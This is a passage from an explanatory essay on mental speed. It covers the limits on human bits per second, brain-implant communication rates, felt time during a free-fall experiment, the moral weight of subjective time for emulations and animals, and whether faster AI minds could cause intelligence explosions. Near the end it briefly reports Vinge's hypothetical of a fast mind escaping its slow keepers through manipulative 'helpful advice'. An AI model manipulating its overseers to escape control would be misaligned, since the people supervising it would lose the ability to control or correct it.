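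A different objection is that people take in a lot of information without noticing. Zheng and Meister consider experiments in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw only lines within about 20 degrees of vertical, instead of lines at every angle. Learning this narrower range takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The example suggests that a large number of images can teach a brain very little, though it covers only one simple kind of learning.

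### Two decisions at once

Psychologists found a limit between perception and action long before anyone built a brain implant. When two stimuli that need different responses come close together, people respond late to the second, often by several hundred milliseconds, a delay called the *psychological refractory period*. Harold Pashler attributes it to a *central bottleneck*, meaning that a person can perceive one stimulus while deciding how to respond to another, but can make only one such decision at a time.

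Suppose each of two tasks takes 100 ms to perceive the stimulus, 150 ms to decide on a response and 100 ms to make the movement. The stimulus for task 2 appears 50 ms after the stimulus for task 1. Times in the table are in milliseconds from the start of task 1.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 2, perceiving twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus appears | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Perception ends | 100 | 150 | 100 |
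| Decision begins | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| Decision ends | 250 | 400 | 400 |
| Movement ends | 350 | 500 | 500 |

At normal speed, the person has perceived the second stimulus by 150 ms but can't start deciding what to do about it until 250 ms. Halving the time she takes to perceive it doesn't let her decide any sooner, because she then waits 50 ms longer. In Schweickert's terms, the perception stage has 100 ms of slack.

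An interface that sped up perception would probably help with both tasks. Task 1 would then release the bottleneck 50 ms earlier, and task 2 would finish at 450 ms. Making both decisions twice as fast instead, with everything else unchanged, would save 150 ms, and task 2 would finish at 350 ms.

When tasks keep coming, a better interface can reduce the delay before each response without increasing the number of responses per second. A perfect interface that removed all the time for perception and movement would cut the response time to a single stimulus from 350 ms to 150 ms. But in a steady stream of tasks, perception and movement already overlap with other decisions, so the person would still make one decision every 150 ms, or 6.7 a second. With four equally likely responses, each decision carries 2 bits, giving about 13 bits per second with or without the interface.

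According to *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, hundreds of studies support the idea that choosing a response is the overloaded stage, but nobody has explained why it is overloaded. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes a disagreement about whether people decide one thing at a time because the brain's structure forces them to or as a strategy. The bottleneck may not apply to every decision, since the two decisions seemed to overlap in the easier version of Greenwald's experiment with words and arrows.

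A shortage of neurons probably doesn't explain the limit. Zheng and Meister mention a realistic model of a decision-making circuit that needs only 2,000 neurons, and they calculate that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. They suggest that thinking is limited because it evolved from the control of movement. An early animal following a smell could be in only one place and move in only one direction, so it had no need to make several decisions at once. This explanation is speculative, but if such a limit is built into how the brain makes decisions, connecting more electrodes would not remove it.

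### How fast people communicate through implants

Implants greatly help people who can't speak or move, but they don't yet let anyone communicate faster than a healthy person talks. Scimex's *New records in brain-computer interfaces set* reports two systems from 2023 that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a system that people use by trying to move their fingers as if typing. One user reached 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of the words wrong.

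The best evidence from daily life comes from Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that Harrell averaged 56 words a minute over two years of using a speech implant at home. The last column of the table follows Zheng and Meister in counting five characters per word and one bit per character, and ignores errors.

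| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, attempted typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Implant, speech at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Implant, faster of the 2023 speech systems | 78 | 6.5 |
| Skilled typing | 120 | 10 |
| Recommended pace for narration | 160 | 13 |

These implants could therefore become two or three times faster without disproving Zheng and Meister's estimate. Some of the improvement might come from having patients speak silently. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports that a woman with ALS produced about 80 Chinese characters a minute when she tried to speak aloud and about 110 when she spoke silently. Silent speech was less accurate, at over 90% instead of over 95%. Trying to move weakened muscles may have been slowing her down, in which case bypassing them removed a bottleneck. But this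 is one patient, and the gain was less than 40%.

Engineers have also shortened the delay between the brain signal and the sound. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) describes a system that turns brain signals directly into a voice within 10 ms, with 94% of the words intelligible. A delay this short should make conversation much more natural, though the speaker still has to think of what to say.

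Implants may have caught up with healthy hands at moving a cursor. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that, by Neuralink's own figures, several participants exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that people usually reach with a mouse. One passed 10 in his first week. These rates are still close to what Zheng and Meister would expect.

Paradromics advertises a much higher figure, over 200 bits per second, for its own implant. That benchmark measures how much information the device can transfer, not how fast a person communicates through it. Jiang distinguishes three quantities that people tend to conflate as "bandwidth": the signals an implant can record, the brain states a computer can tell apart, and what a person means to express. A computer might detect a word that someone is reading silently or has decided not to say. She has to choose or confirm the word before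 it counts as something she has said, and that takes time however many electrodes she has.

Prediction software can help by guessing what she wants to say. A skilled typist needs 50 seconds to write a 100-word email of 500 characters. If a computer offers eight drafts, picking one takes only 3 bits, but reading all eight at 40 characters a second takes 100 seconds, twice as long as typing the email. If the computer offers a single draft that is good enough to send, she can check it in about 12 seconds and send it about four times as fast as if she had typed it, mainly because the computer has done most of the writing.

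## Felt time during a frightening fall

Reaction times and bits per second measure a mind's speed from the outside. Someone whose mind sped up might also notice that events seemed to last longer. People who survive accidents often describe something like this. In a 1976 survey of 85 survivors by Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti, 75% said time had seemed to slow down and 68% said their thoughts had sped up. A student whose car's steering failed at 60 miles an hour told them a few seconds had felt like five minutes.

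A slow-motion film of a hummingbird shows single wingbeats because the camera took more pictures per second. If a frightened person's whole experience sped up in the same way, she should also see things that are normally too quick for her. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested this in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* by dropping people backwards off a tower into a net.

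### A display too fast to read

Each volunteer wore a display on the forearm that flickered between a pair of digits and their negative image. Anyone can read the digits when the flicker is slow, but when it is fast the two images blend into a uniform glow, because the visual system merges things that arrive within a short window, usually about 80 ms. On the ground, the researchers measured the flicker period at which each person could no longer read the digits. It averaged 47 ms for the 13 people tested by day and 33 ms for the seven tested at night. For the fall, the researchers made the period 6 ms shorter.

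The volunteers fell 31 metres in 2.49 seconds. One of the 20 kept her eyes shut throughout, so the researchers excluded her. Seven also used a stopwatch to estimate how long the fall took. After watching somebody else fall, they imagined falling themselves and timed it at 2.17 seconds on average. After their own fall, they timed it again from memory at 2.96 seconds, which is 36% longer.

If vision had sped up by 36%, a period of 41 ms would have looked like one of 56 ms, which is slow enough for the average daytime volunteer to read. Stetson and colleagues calculated that the falling volunteers should then have got 79% of the digits right. The volunteers did much worse, and no better than people who took the same test on the ground.

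The researchers concluded that subjective time does not speed up or slow down as a whole. How long an event seems to last can change while *temporal resolution*, which is how finely a person can tell events apart in time, stays the same. They suggested that fear makes the brain store a richer memory, and that people later mistake the richness for length. On this account, the fall did not feel slow while it was happening.

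### Whether time slowed for the volunteers

The stopwatch result is weak evidence because it comes from seven people and compares a remembered fall with an imagined one. Arstila (2012), in *Time slows down during accidents*, points out that people tend to underestimate how long a task will take before they have done it. The estimate for the imagined fall was 0.32 seconds too short and the estimate for the remembered fall was 0.47 seconds too long, so about two-fifths of the difference comes from underestimating the imagined fall.

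The volunteers said the fall had seemed to take a very long time, but Stetson and colleagues don't report asking whether it had happened in slow motion. The volunteers had also chosen to fall and knew about the net. In Noyes and Kletti's study, 80% of people who had believed they were about to die reported slowed time, compared with 65% of those who hadn't.

The reading test has problems too. Falling backwards is distracting, and some volunteers may have had their eyes open for only part of the 2.49 seconds. If distraction made the digits harder to read while fear sharpened vision slightly, the two effects could have cancelled out, leaving scores the same as on the ground.

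Arstila's main objection is that flicker was the wrong thing to measure. The early stages of vision, which limit how fast a flicker people can see, work on a scale of about 50 ms. Later stages, such as recognising a word, take about 200 ms. He proposes that sudden danger releases norepinephrine across the brain, which speeds up thought and attention and makes the world look slow by comparison. The early stages need not change for this to happen. He argues that if only the early stages sped up, events should seem too fast, as in an action film with very short shots, because people would see more than they could take in.

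He also thinks the memory explanation doesn't explain the racing thoughts. If someone had the usual number of thoughts during a fall and later overestimated its length, she should remember thinking slowly. Some survivors also seem to have acted on their extra thoughts. A jet pilot whose nose wheel collapsed during launch said he had recalled more than a dozen necessary actions in about three seconds. This is suggestive, but a trained pilot may run through a practised drill quickly without thinking any faster than usual. Surveys of survivors also miss the people who froze and died.

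Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Distortions to Passage of Time Judgements (POTJ) due to virtual threat*, 44 people moved around a virtual environment at an apparent height of 200 metres. Those whose skin conductance showed stronger arousal reported that time passed more slowly. In *Emotional response evoked by viewing facial expression pictures*, people's temporal resolution improved while they looked at a fearful face. But in *Effects of Emotional Facial Expression on the Temporal Resolution of Visual Processing*, Kobayashi and Ichikawa (2019) found that it got worse just after a fearful face disappeared.

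A 2012 experiment by Nobuhiro Hagura and colleagues provides the clearest contrary result, though it didn't involve fear. People who were about to reach for something saw flicker as slower, judged images to last longer and spotted more letters in a rapid series. Felt duration and temporal resolution can therefore change together, and the free-fall experiment suggests only that they don't have to.

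### How much experience fits into an hour

An emulation might run a thousand times as fast as a brain, and for years rather than the few seconds of an accident. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that a conscious emulation at that speed would live through about 17 minutes of subjective time in each second of clock time. They distinguish this from misjudging how much time has passed. A stimulant may make a person's thoughts race, but it probably doesn't speed up the brain's basic operations much. The person has more thoughts and spends less subjective time on each. So a volunteer who remembers a 2.49-second fall as lasting three seconds may not have had any extra experience.

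Bostrom and Yudkowsky then propose a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. When the length of an experience matters morally in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". Suppose a court sentences the fast emulation to four years in prison. The emulation would experience four years by the clock as 4,000 years, but it would serve four subjective years in about a day and a half. If the emulation and a human being were in equal pain, the principle would make it more urgent to help the emulation, because it would experience each minute of delay as nearly 17 hours of pain. They state the principle but don't argue for it.

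In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen argues against the view that how long an experience feels affects how good or bad it is for someone. He first sets aside beliefs about time, because someone who has been in pain for six minutes is no better off for believing it was five. If felt duration matters, it must be a feature of the experience itself, and he considers two theories of what that feature could be.

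One theory, which Arstila shares with Phillips (2013, *Perceiving the Passing of Time*), is that time feels slow when a person has unusually many thoughts during an event. Mogensen replies that a pain is no worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts and memories are moving faster alongside it. Racing thoughts might make her dwell on the pain and so feel it more intensely, but that would not change its duration.

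The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film's, and that time feels slower when there are more frames per second. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience would have no frames to count, yet a longer pain would still be worse for it. Extra frames might matter if people were briefly unconscious between them. But if each frame lasted 30 ms and each gap 70 ms, filling every gap with pain would multiply the total by only 3.3, not by a thousand. Even then, the pain would be worse simply because it filled more clock time.

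Many people accept the principle because of a thought experiment about copies. Mogensen imagines a complete recording of a woman's brain activity from birth to death. Engineers use it to simulate the life of the woman, Simone, at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Every run contains the same experiences in the same order, and none of the Simones can tell how fast she is running. So each life seems to contain the same amount of pain and pleasure.

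Mogensen answers that two experiences can match moment by moment without being equally bad. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels an unchanging pain for one second and later for two seconds. Each moment of the shorter pain feels exactly like the moment twice as far into the longer one, but the longer pain is clearly worse.

A defender of the principle can reply that the two-second pain involves twice as much activity in the mind that feels it, whereas all of Simone's runs involve the same amount. Mogensen would probably say that this reply assumes what the thought experiment was supposed to prove, that the right measure is activity rather than clock time.

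But measuring pain by the clock gives a strange result when a mind is greatly slowed. Suppose the emulation that an operator slowed a millionfold for a week had a headache at the time. If only clock time counts, it suffered for the whole week, though less than a second went by for it and it could never tell otherwise from its thoughts or memories. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the intuition that subjective time matters is very strong when the two measures differ this much. Mogensen challenges those who share this intuition to explain what felt duration is and why it should matter, but he doesn't claim to have disproved it.

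### Flicker and the experience of animals

The principle could also affect how people treat animals. Rethink Priorities' *The Subjective Experience of Time* argues that songbirds and honey bees probably suffer more per minute of pain than comparable animals whose experience runs more slowly. Animals can't report how long a minute feels, so researchers need a measurable proxy. One candidate is the *critical flicker-fusion frequency*, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady.

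Jason Schukraft collected thresholds for 70 species in Rethink Priorities' *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?* The last column of the table shows how fast each animal's experience would run if its speed were proportional to the threshold, though Schukraft warns against assuming that it is.

| Animal | Threshold (flashes per second) | Implied rate of experience (human = 1) |
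|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 0.25 |
| Trout | 27 | 0.45 |
| Human | 60 | 1 |
| Salmon | 72 | 1.2 |
| Dog | 80 | 1.3 |
| Pied flycatcher | 146 | 2.4 |
| Honey bee | 200 | 3.3 |

The case for using fast vision as a proxy for fast experience starts from evolution. Fast vision uses energy, so it benefits an animal only if the animal can act on what it sees. If acting well takes a conscious decision, as when a ground squirrel chooses which alarm call to give, then faster experience would help too. Some evidence also suggests that the senses share a common pace. People need about the same minimum gap between two signals to tell which came first, whether they see, hear or feel them.

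Many uses of fast vision need no conscious decision. A fly can chase another fly by simple built-in rules, and people pull their hands off a hot stove before they feel the pain. Flicker thresholds also change when experience apparently doesn't. In dim light, a mouse's threshold falls from 44 flashes per second to 18, and human thresholds fall too. Yet to a person in a dimmed room, a fly looks blurrier, not faster, and its buzz stays at the same pitch. Haarlem, in a thesis on temporal resolution, found that thresholds differ substantially between healthy people but stay stable in each person. If these thresholds measured the rate of experience, some people would live through much more in a day than others, which would be surprising.

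Schukraft counts the free-fall experiment as limited evidence against the proxy, with reservations about its size and about whether a safe fall is frightening enough. The result counts against the proxy only if the volunteers' experience actually sped up during the fall. If they only remembered the fall as longer, there would be no reason to expect their thresholds to change.

He puts the chance that species differ in their rate of experience at 71%. If they do, he puts the chance that flicker thresholds roughly track the difference at 55%, and then only among mammals and birds that are active by day and rely on sight. The chance that both are true is therefore about 39%. The 71% and 55% are personal guesses, and he warned against using thresholds uncritically to estimate how much animals matter. According to *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*,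 his research nevertheless led Rethink Priorities to use them as one input to its estimates.

### When only part of a mind speeds up

If every part of a mind sped up equally, the different measures of experienced time would agree. An emulation running ten times as fast would see flicker at up to 600 flashes per second instead of 60, and have ten times as many thoughts per second of clock time. Functionalists therefore expect it to have ten hours' worth of experience in an hour, if it is conscious at all.

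Time wouldn't necessarily seem slow to a mind that was sped up as a whole. Phillips discusses Speeded-Up Earth, an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke in which everything happens twice as fast as it does here. Phillips thinks a person there would have the same sense of time as his double on ordinary Earth, because people perceive durations only relative to other durations and to their own thoughts. Chalmers is sympathetic to this view, but Peacocke uses the example to argue for the opposite one.

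When only part of a mind speeds up, the measures can give different results. Suppose a woman normally has two thoughts a second, and judges durations by an internal clock whose ticks she has learned to treat as seconds. She falls for three seconds.

| What runs twice as fast | Fastest flicker she can see | Thoughts during the fall | Her estimate of its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 per second | 6 | 3 s |
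| Only early vision | 120 per second | 6 | 3 s |
| Only thought | 60 per second | 12 | 3 s |
| Only the internal clock | 60 per second | 6 | 6 s |
| Everything | 120 per second | 12 | 6 s |

The rats with a warmed striatum resemble the woman with the fast clock, since they judged intervals to be longer but didn't move any sooner. Arstila's accident victims would have faster thought and perhaps a faster clock, but their early vision would run at its ordinary speed. In such cases it may make no sense to ask how much a person's experience as a whole has sped up, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle gives no answer unless we specify which process counts.

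For pain, the obvious candidate is the brain activity that makes it hurt. If only the woman's thoughts sped up, this activity would go on as before, so Mogensen's claim that her pain would be no worse is persuasive. In a uniform speed-up, this activity would run faster too, and his point about racing thoughts would no longer apply.

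## A fast mind in a world that stays slow

An emulation could run thousands of times faster than a brain while everything around it kept its usual pace. The whole mind would then be like a single sped-up part, and its surroundings like the part that stayed slow. Bostrom calls a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, a *speed superintelligence*. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book in which the simplest example is an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain. It could read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. An emulation running a million times faster than a brain could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

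Bostrom imagines this mind watching a friend drop a teacup, which seems to take several hours to reach the carpet. A cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes to such a mind, so a fall of several hours would require a much higher drop. Using an ordinary body would be just as tedious, since a one-second reach for a book would seem to last nearly three hours.

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's suggestion that the mind might cope by being virtual or very tiny. A simulated room can run at the same speed as the mind inside it. A tiny body helps because small things can move back and forth more often than large ones. A limb 10,000 times shorter than another of the same shape and material naturally vibrates about 10,000 times as often. An arm to suit this mind would be less than a tenth of a millimetre long, which is too small to catch the teacup.

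Distance would matter more too. Light takes about 67 ms to travel halfway round the world, which would be 11 minutes to a mind running 10,000 times faster and over 18 hours to one running a million times faster. Fast minds that wanted to talk to one another would have shorter delays if they lived close together.

### Speeding up the agent or its environment

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) asks how a change of speed affects the quality of a mind's decisions. He considers speeding up an agent, the environment it observes and acts on, or both. Suppose, for example, that the agent normally makes 10 observations and takes 100 steps of reasoning per second.

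| What runs ten times as fast | Observations per second of clock time | Steps of reasoning per second of clock time | Steps per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Agent and environment | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Only the environment | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Only the agent | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |

If an agent and its environment speed up together, they interact exactly as before, and the agent can't tell that anything has happened. If it could see a world outside its environment, that world would appear to slow down. Hutter writes that the people there would seem slower to the agent "but not dumber".

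If only the environment speeds up, the agent's decisions are better informed but less carefully reasoned, because it gets more information before each action and has less time to think about it. Hutter compares this to speeding up colleagues who respond very slowly. It would help you get more done, and to you it would feel the same as being slowed down yourself. But an agent that could look up anything instantly would soon have more information than it could search through.

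In Bostrom's emulation, only the agent speeds up. The agent in the table gets one observation instead of ten in each second of its own time, so by its own clock its decisions are better reasoned but less informed. In outside time, ten observations still arrive each second, and it can think ten times as long about each. A whole mind that knows it is fast can wait for more evidence, unlike a decision circuit that runs too fast and settles on an answer too early.

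Hutter suspects, though less confidently, that there is a limit to how much an agent can do with a fixed amount of information. DeBardeleben (2026) describes a possible example in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. A program by Pal and colleagues built a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the program any further from its starting point, although it kept finding new connections among them. DeBardeleben suggests that a fresh starting point or a real experiment may then be more useful than another round of thinking.

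### Why speed and intelligence are hard to separate

Suppose two programs always give the same answers, but one gives them sooner. Hutter asks whether the faster one is more intelligent. If intelligence depends only on which answers a system gives, the two are equally intelligent, which fits Chalmers's view that speed and intelligence are separate.

But many AI programs are *anytime algorithms*, which can give an answer whenever someone stops them and tend to give better answers the longer they run. If two copies of such a program have one minute to answer, the copy on the faster computer will usually do better.

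How much thinking faster improves the result depends on the task and the program. In noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy, and a player who has mastered it can't improve by thinking faster. Perfect play also exists in chess, but finding it by searching every possible line to the end of the game would take far too much computing, so a faster player can get closer to it. On messier problems, especially those that involve learning, many programs stop improving well short of the best possible answer, however long they run.

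Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The most intelligent possible agent by this measure is AIXI, a theoretical design that would make the best decision in any situation if it had infinite computing power. Enough speed therefore produces intelligence, but only with the right program, which is why Hutter finds it hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

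### Doublings that take half as long each time

A fast mind might also use its speed to design faster computers for itself. Hutter quotes a short argument that Yudkowsky published in 1996. If computing speed doubles every two years because of human researchers' work, AIs with human abilities should also need two years of work to double it. But once they run on the new computers, they do two years' work in one year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. The total time is

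2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the AIs are 1,024 times faster, and only a day and a half of the four years remains. Infinitely many more doublings have to fit into that day and a half. Hutter calls this a *speed explosion*.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already made a similar argument about the number of researchers instead of their speed. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that doubling the community of computer scientists would cut this to two. Let c be the size of the community, counting machines as well as people, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Then

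dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

R is the amount spent each year on artificial researchers, and A is set so that x doubles every four years when c is 1. As computing gets cheaper, R buys more researchers, who make computing cheaper still, so c reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes about 11 years if R would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price. With a tenth of that budget, it takes only about twice as long.

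Neither Solomonoff nor Yudkowsky took the infinity literally. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold. The cost of computing had kept falling only because engineers had invented radically new technologies, and he could not be sure they would continue to. Yudkowsky explained in 1998 that his argument illustrated positive feedback and was not a plausible scenario, partly because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever.

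In Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), the argument also assumes that the engineers, chip buyers and factory investors all run on the chips the engineers design. Robots give them sensors and hands that speed up too. Giving human engineers faster computers would be very different. Yudkowsky guessed that computers from ten years in the future would have shortened each doubling for Intel's engineers from 18 months to about 17. A commenter objected that modern chips are too complex to design without modern computers. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could link many old computers together, though he admitted that he didn't work at Intel.

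One slow step is enough to remove the infinity. Suppose making and testing the chips takes six months of the original two years, and the factory doesn't speed up.

| Doubling | Time if every step speeds up | Time if six months stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second | 12 months | 15 months |
| Third | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| Fourth | 3 months | 8.3 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 7.1 months |
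| First ten together | 4 years | 8 years |
| First twenty together | 4 years | 13 years |

With a slow factory, each doubling takes at least six months. By Amdahl's law, designers who do three-quarters of the work can make the process at most four times as fast, however fast they think. But a computer that doubles in speed every six months is still improving very quickly. The factory rules out infinite speed in four years, but the designers would still have plenty of time to become a thousand times faster.

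AI researchers might avoid waiting for a chip factory by improving their programs instead of their chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do eventually limit overall progress. Experiments on AI systems also take time, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review, found no direct evidence on how much these delays would slow progress.

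### "Thinkism"

The writer Kevin Kelly makes a more general objection in *Thinkism*, published on The Technium. The title is his name for the mistaken belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a prediction that a smarter-than-human AI would solve protein folding in a few hours, order some proteins by email and have advanced nanotechnology within days. Kelly thought not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

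He argues that nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading everything written about cells and thinking hard. Somebody has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. A computer can run a simulated cell very fast, but scientists have to check the simulation against real cells, which still run at their normal speed.

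Suppose a biologist has eight equally plausible explanations of a disease that all fit the existing data. She tests them one at a time. Each experiment takes four months, plus two months of planning and analysis. In the worst case she needs seven experiments, which take 42 months in total.

Thinking takes up a third of that time. An emulation of the biologist that ran 10,000 times faster would do all 14 months of it in about an hour, but would still have to wait 28 months for results. By Amdahl's law, it could never be more than 1.5 times as fast as she was. Each four-month experiment would last over 3,300 years by the emulation's clock.

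*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also applies Amdahl's law to science, but treats insight as the slow part. If 90% of scientific work is routine, including running the experiments, and 10% is a chain of insights that must come one after another, then adding AI agents can speed up science at most tenfold. This matches a well-known prediction that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years, but the match is weak evidence because the 90% is an assumption. The limit applies to adding more minds, whereas a faster mind could get through the chain of insights sooner. If Kelly is right, though, it would then have to wait for the routine work.

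### Choosing better experiments

Kelly's objection assumes that a fast thinker would run the same experiments as a slow one. The emulated biologist has thousands of years to look for a better plan. If it can design experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations, it needs only three to narrow eight explanations to one. With enough laboratory space, it might be able to run all three at once.

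| Who does the research, and how | Thinking | Waiting | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, one explanation at a time | 14 months | 28 months | 1 |
| Fast emulation, one explanation at a time | 1 hour | 28 months | 1.5 |
| Fast emulation, ruling out half each time | less than 1 hour | 12 months | 3.5 |
| Fast emulation, the same three experiments at once | less than 1 hour | 4 months | 10.5 |

A human who thought of the halving plan could carry it out in 18 months. Much of the gain therefore comes from the plan and not directly from the speed, but a scientist with more time to think is more likely to find such a plan. No amount of thinking can reduce the number of experiments below three, because two yes-or-no results can distinguish at most four explanations.

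Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and made the prediction about a century of biology, makes a similar reply in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He accepts Kelly's main point, listing the speed of the outside world and the need for data among the limits on what intelligence can do. When each experiment has to build on the one before, some minimum time may be unavoidable. But he expects a very intelligent system to find ways around many of the limits, for example by inventing a test on cells in a dish that replaces a slow experiment on animals.

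Amodei also thinks that a shortage of ideas holds back much of biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took them about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He estimates that discoveries this important could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, partly because most such discoveries don't depend on one another. CRISPR is a less clear-cut example than it looks, because biologists also spent those years doing experiments to find out what it did in bacteria, and the important clue is easy to pick out in hindsight.

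*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates the effect of the delays. Without them, a thousandfold increase in research effort would bring more than a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The paper allows for slow experiments and equipment by assuming that the same progress would take ten times as much thinking, and still considers that much progress in a decade more likely than not. This assumes that more thinking can make up for slow experiments, but under Amdahl's law no amount of thinking shortens a wait.

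Which assumption is better depends on the problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that Einstein didn't arrive at general relativity just by accumulating data. His theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for half a century, so more thought had got more out of old observations. But to check his prediction that the sun bends starlight, astronomers had to wait for a total eclipse, which faster thinking could not have brought forward.

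Simulations can replace some experiments. Vinge argues that people solve problems much faster than evolution because they can run "what if's" in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can try things out in the world. A faster mind could run them faster still. DeBardeleben thinks a simulation that scientists have checked against reality can rule out many candidates before anyone needs a laboratory.

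Simulation can't settle every question, however. The emulated biologist could simulate what each of the eight explanations predicts, which would help it design the three experiments. But it couldn't simulate the actual disease without first deciding which explanation to build in. It would also have to wait for slow simulations, and one that took a week on an ordinary computer would take about 190 years by the emulation's own clock.

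### A dog's mind at high speed

The emulated biologist has an advantage unrelated to speed, because it started as a biologist. Vinge doubted that a sped-up dog would reach any human insight in a thousand years, but he thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired its mind first. This suggests that the dog needs a better way of thinking rather than more time. In Hutter's terms, the dog's mind would be like one of the programs that stop improving long before they reach the best answer.

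Differences between species support this. Hutter observes that people are more intelligent than dogs, not faster, even if nobody can say exactly why. *Sustained Strong Recursion* makes the same point about chimpanzees, whose skulls have about a quarter the capacity of human skulls. A chimpanzee can't do in four years, or even a hundred, what a person does in one.

Bostrom puts minds that are better in this way in a separate category, *quality superintelligence*. Such a mind can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, but isn't necessarily faster at the things people can do. It would compare to us roughly as we compare to other animals, or as a healthy person compares to someone who lacks a particular mental ability. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that preceded the book of that name, Bostrom (2009) says that artificial neurons could run a million times faster than real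 ones, but that better designs and ways of learning, though harder to predict, might matter even more.

His third category, *collective superintelligence*, is many smaller minds working together. *Superintelligence 5* compares ten people looking for a fact online with one person who thinks ten times as fast. The fast person finds it in a tenth of the usual time, while the ten people finish only a little sooner than one person at normal speed would. The guide suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, though a group may benefit from its members' different knowledge and approaches.

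Bostrom argues that each of these kinds of superintelligence could eventually create the others. A sped-up neuroscientist could spend centuries of her own time designing a better mind, then build it or become it. The sped-up dog couldn't begin, because it has no language to state the problem in and no way to record its progress. For the neuroscientist, the hard part would be finding the right design, and nobody knows whether some designs are beyond what humans can discover, no matter how much time they have.

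A human mind might not stay useful for that long. Vinge guessed that a sped-up human mind would "probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". He was discussing a mind running a million times faster than its human keepers, so three weeks outside would be about 57,000 years for the mind. His estimate therefore seems too long. Unless someone also improved the mind's memory, it would forget most of what it had worked out.

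### What extra thinking time can replace

A faster mind can reach sooner whatever it would eventually have worked out from what it already knew. Mathematics is the clearest example, because a mathematician can find and check a proof without waiting for anything outside. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model that had worked on about 4,000 open problems. According to DeBardeleben, an average result took the equivalent of about three hours' thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of the company's commercial products. Speed would have been little use to the model without mathematical ability, so the results show what the two can do together when nothing outside slows them down. The delay now comes afterwards, while other mathematicians review and absorb the results.

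Extra thinking time can't replace a measurement that nobody has made. If a drug's benefits appear only after people have taken it for five years, a mind running 10,000 times faster can think for 50,000 years without finding out whether the drug works. The mind might infer that a blood test after one month should predict the result. But somebody would still have to check the test against patients' results after five years, unless existing records already contained the answer.

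Extra time also can't replace other people's decisions. DeBardeleben expects institutions to remain a bottleneck because someone has to be accountable for choices such as which risks to accept. Vinge imagines a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and is sure that the prisoner could eventually get free by offering "helpful advice". The prisoner could spend ten years preparing the next remark, and the masters would notice a pause of about five minutes. But if a master took ten seconds to answer, the prisoner would wait almost four months to find out whether the advice had worked.

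## Game programs and language models on faster hardware

When a fast mind doesn't have to wait for the outside world, its gain from speed depends on how much its performance improves when it thinks longer. This is easiest to measure in computer programs, because a program can move to a faster computer with every instruction unchanged, while warming a ganglion or giving people nicotine changes several processes by different amounts.

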